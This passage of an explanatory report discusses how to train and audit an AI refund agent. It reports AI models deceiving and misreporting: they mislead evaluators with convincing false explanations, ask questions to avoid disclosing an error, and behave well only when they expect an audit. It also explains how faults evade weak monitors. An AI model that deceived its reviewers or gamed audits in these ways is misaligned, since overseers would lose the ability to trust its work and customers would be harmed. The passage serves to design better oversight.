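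MONA does not prevent deception within a single step. A refund proposal with a convincing but false explanation is one action, and it earns approval immediately. Wen and colleagues' models misled people in this way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that MONA may prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers do not understand. In 2025 they recommended MONA for future, more capable systems, not for those in use at the time. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, so there is little evidence that MONA works for longer office tasks.

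### Charging for needless questions

When asking questions carries no penalty, an agent that expects a heavy penalty for mistakes will ask too many. Suppose a correct refund earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and asking the customer or a colleague doesn't change the score. The agent then proposes a refund only when its chance of being right is above 90%. It has no reason to open the order and find the answer if doing so lowers its score.

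Deducting 1 point for every question lowers the agent's threshold for proposing a refund from 90% to 80%. The agent asks less, but it also proposes refunds that have almost a one-in-five chance of being wrong. It would be better to deduct the point only for questions that the case file already answers. The agent would then keep its 90% threshold when information is missing, and could avoid the penalty by reading the file when the answer is there. Reviewers would have to mark whether questions were necessary, perhaps for a random sample of 100 a month.

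Cursor's experience shows that changing the reward can stop the drift towards asking questions. Its article does not describe the change or report whether Composer still asks when it should. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions a separate evaluation of how the model handles ambiguous prompts, which could detect whether it now asks too rarely. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, the model sometimes asked for more details to avoid mentioning an error. A penalty for asking questions would also discourage this behaviour.

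### Audits kept out of training

To find out which part of the pass rate has changed, the shop needs judgements that the agent has not learned to satisfy. It can pick 200 approved refunds at random and give them to an experienced auditor with plenty of time. In the example at the start of this section, the auditor should find about 15 bad refunds before training. After the pass rate rises to 92%, the auditor should find about 3 if the rise came from the agent making fewer mistakes, or about 35 if it came from reviewers missing more.

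The result stays informative only if it isn't used as another reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist a weak antibiotic, because the faults that survive are the ones the monitor misses. The shop also runs a random audit to correct its training weights, but the same cases can't serve both purposes, so it should keep some of them, randomly chosen, out of training.

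Using audit results to choose between versions also makes the audit less reliable, though more slowly. If a developer trains 50 agents and releases the one with the best audit result, part of that agent's advantage will come from luck or a tendency to make errors the auditor overlooks. Auditing a fresh sample of the chosen agent's actions gives a fairer estimate.

An agent that follows its grader might behave well only when it expects an audit. The shop can prevent this by choosing which cases to audit after the agent has finished them, so that nothing in the agent's context shows which ones will be checked. The sample should include both approved and unreviewed refunds. The auditors also need more information than the reviewers had, such as the warehouse record or a call to the customer. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's work can be misled in the same way as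 its evaluators.

When an audit finds a new kind of error, the shop should first look for a cause outside the agent, as Cursor did when it traced the broken calls to its rule for discarding data. Once the shop has used the audited cases to design a fix, it can add them to the training set, but it then needs newly drawn cases to test whether the fix worked.
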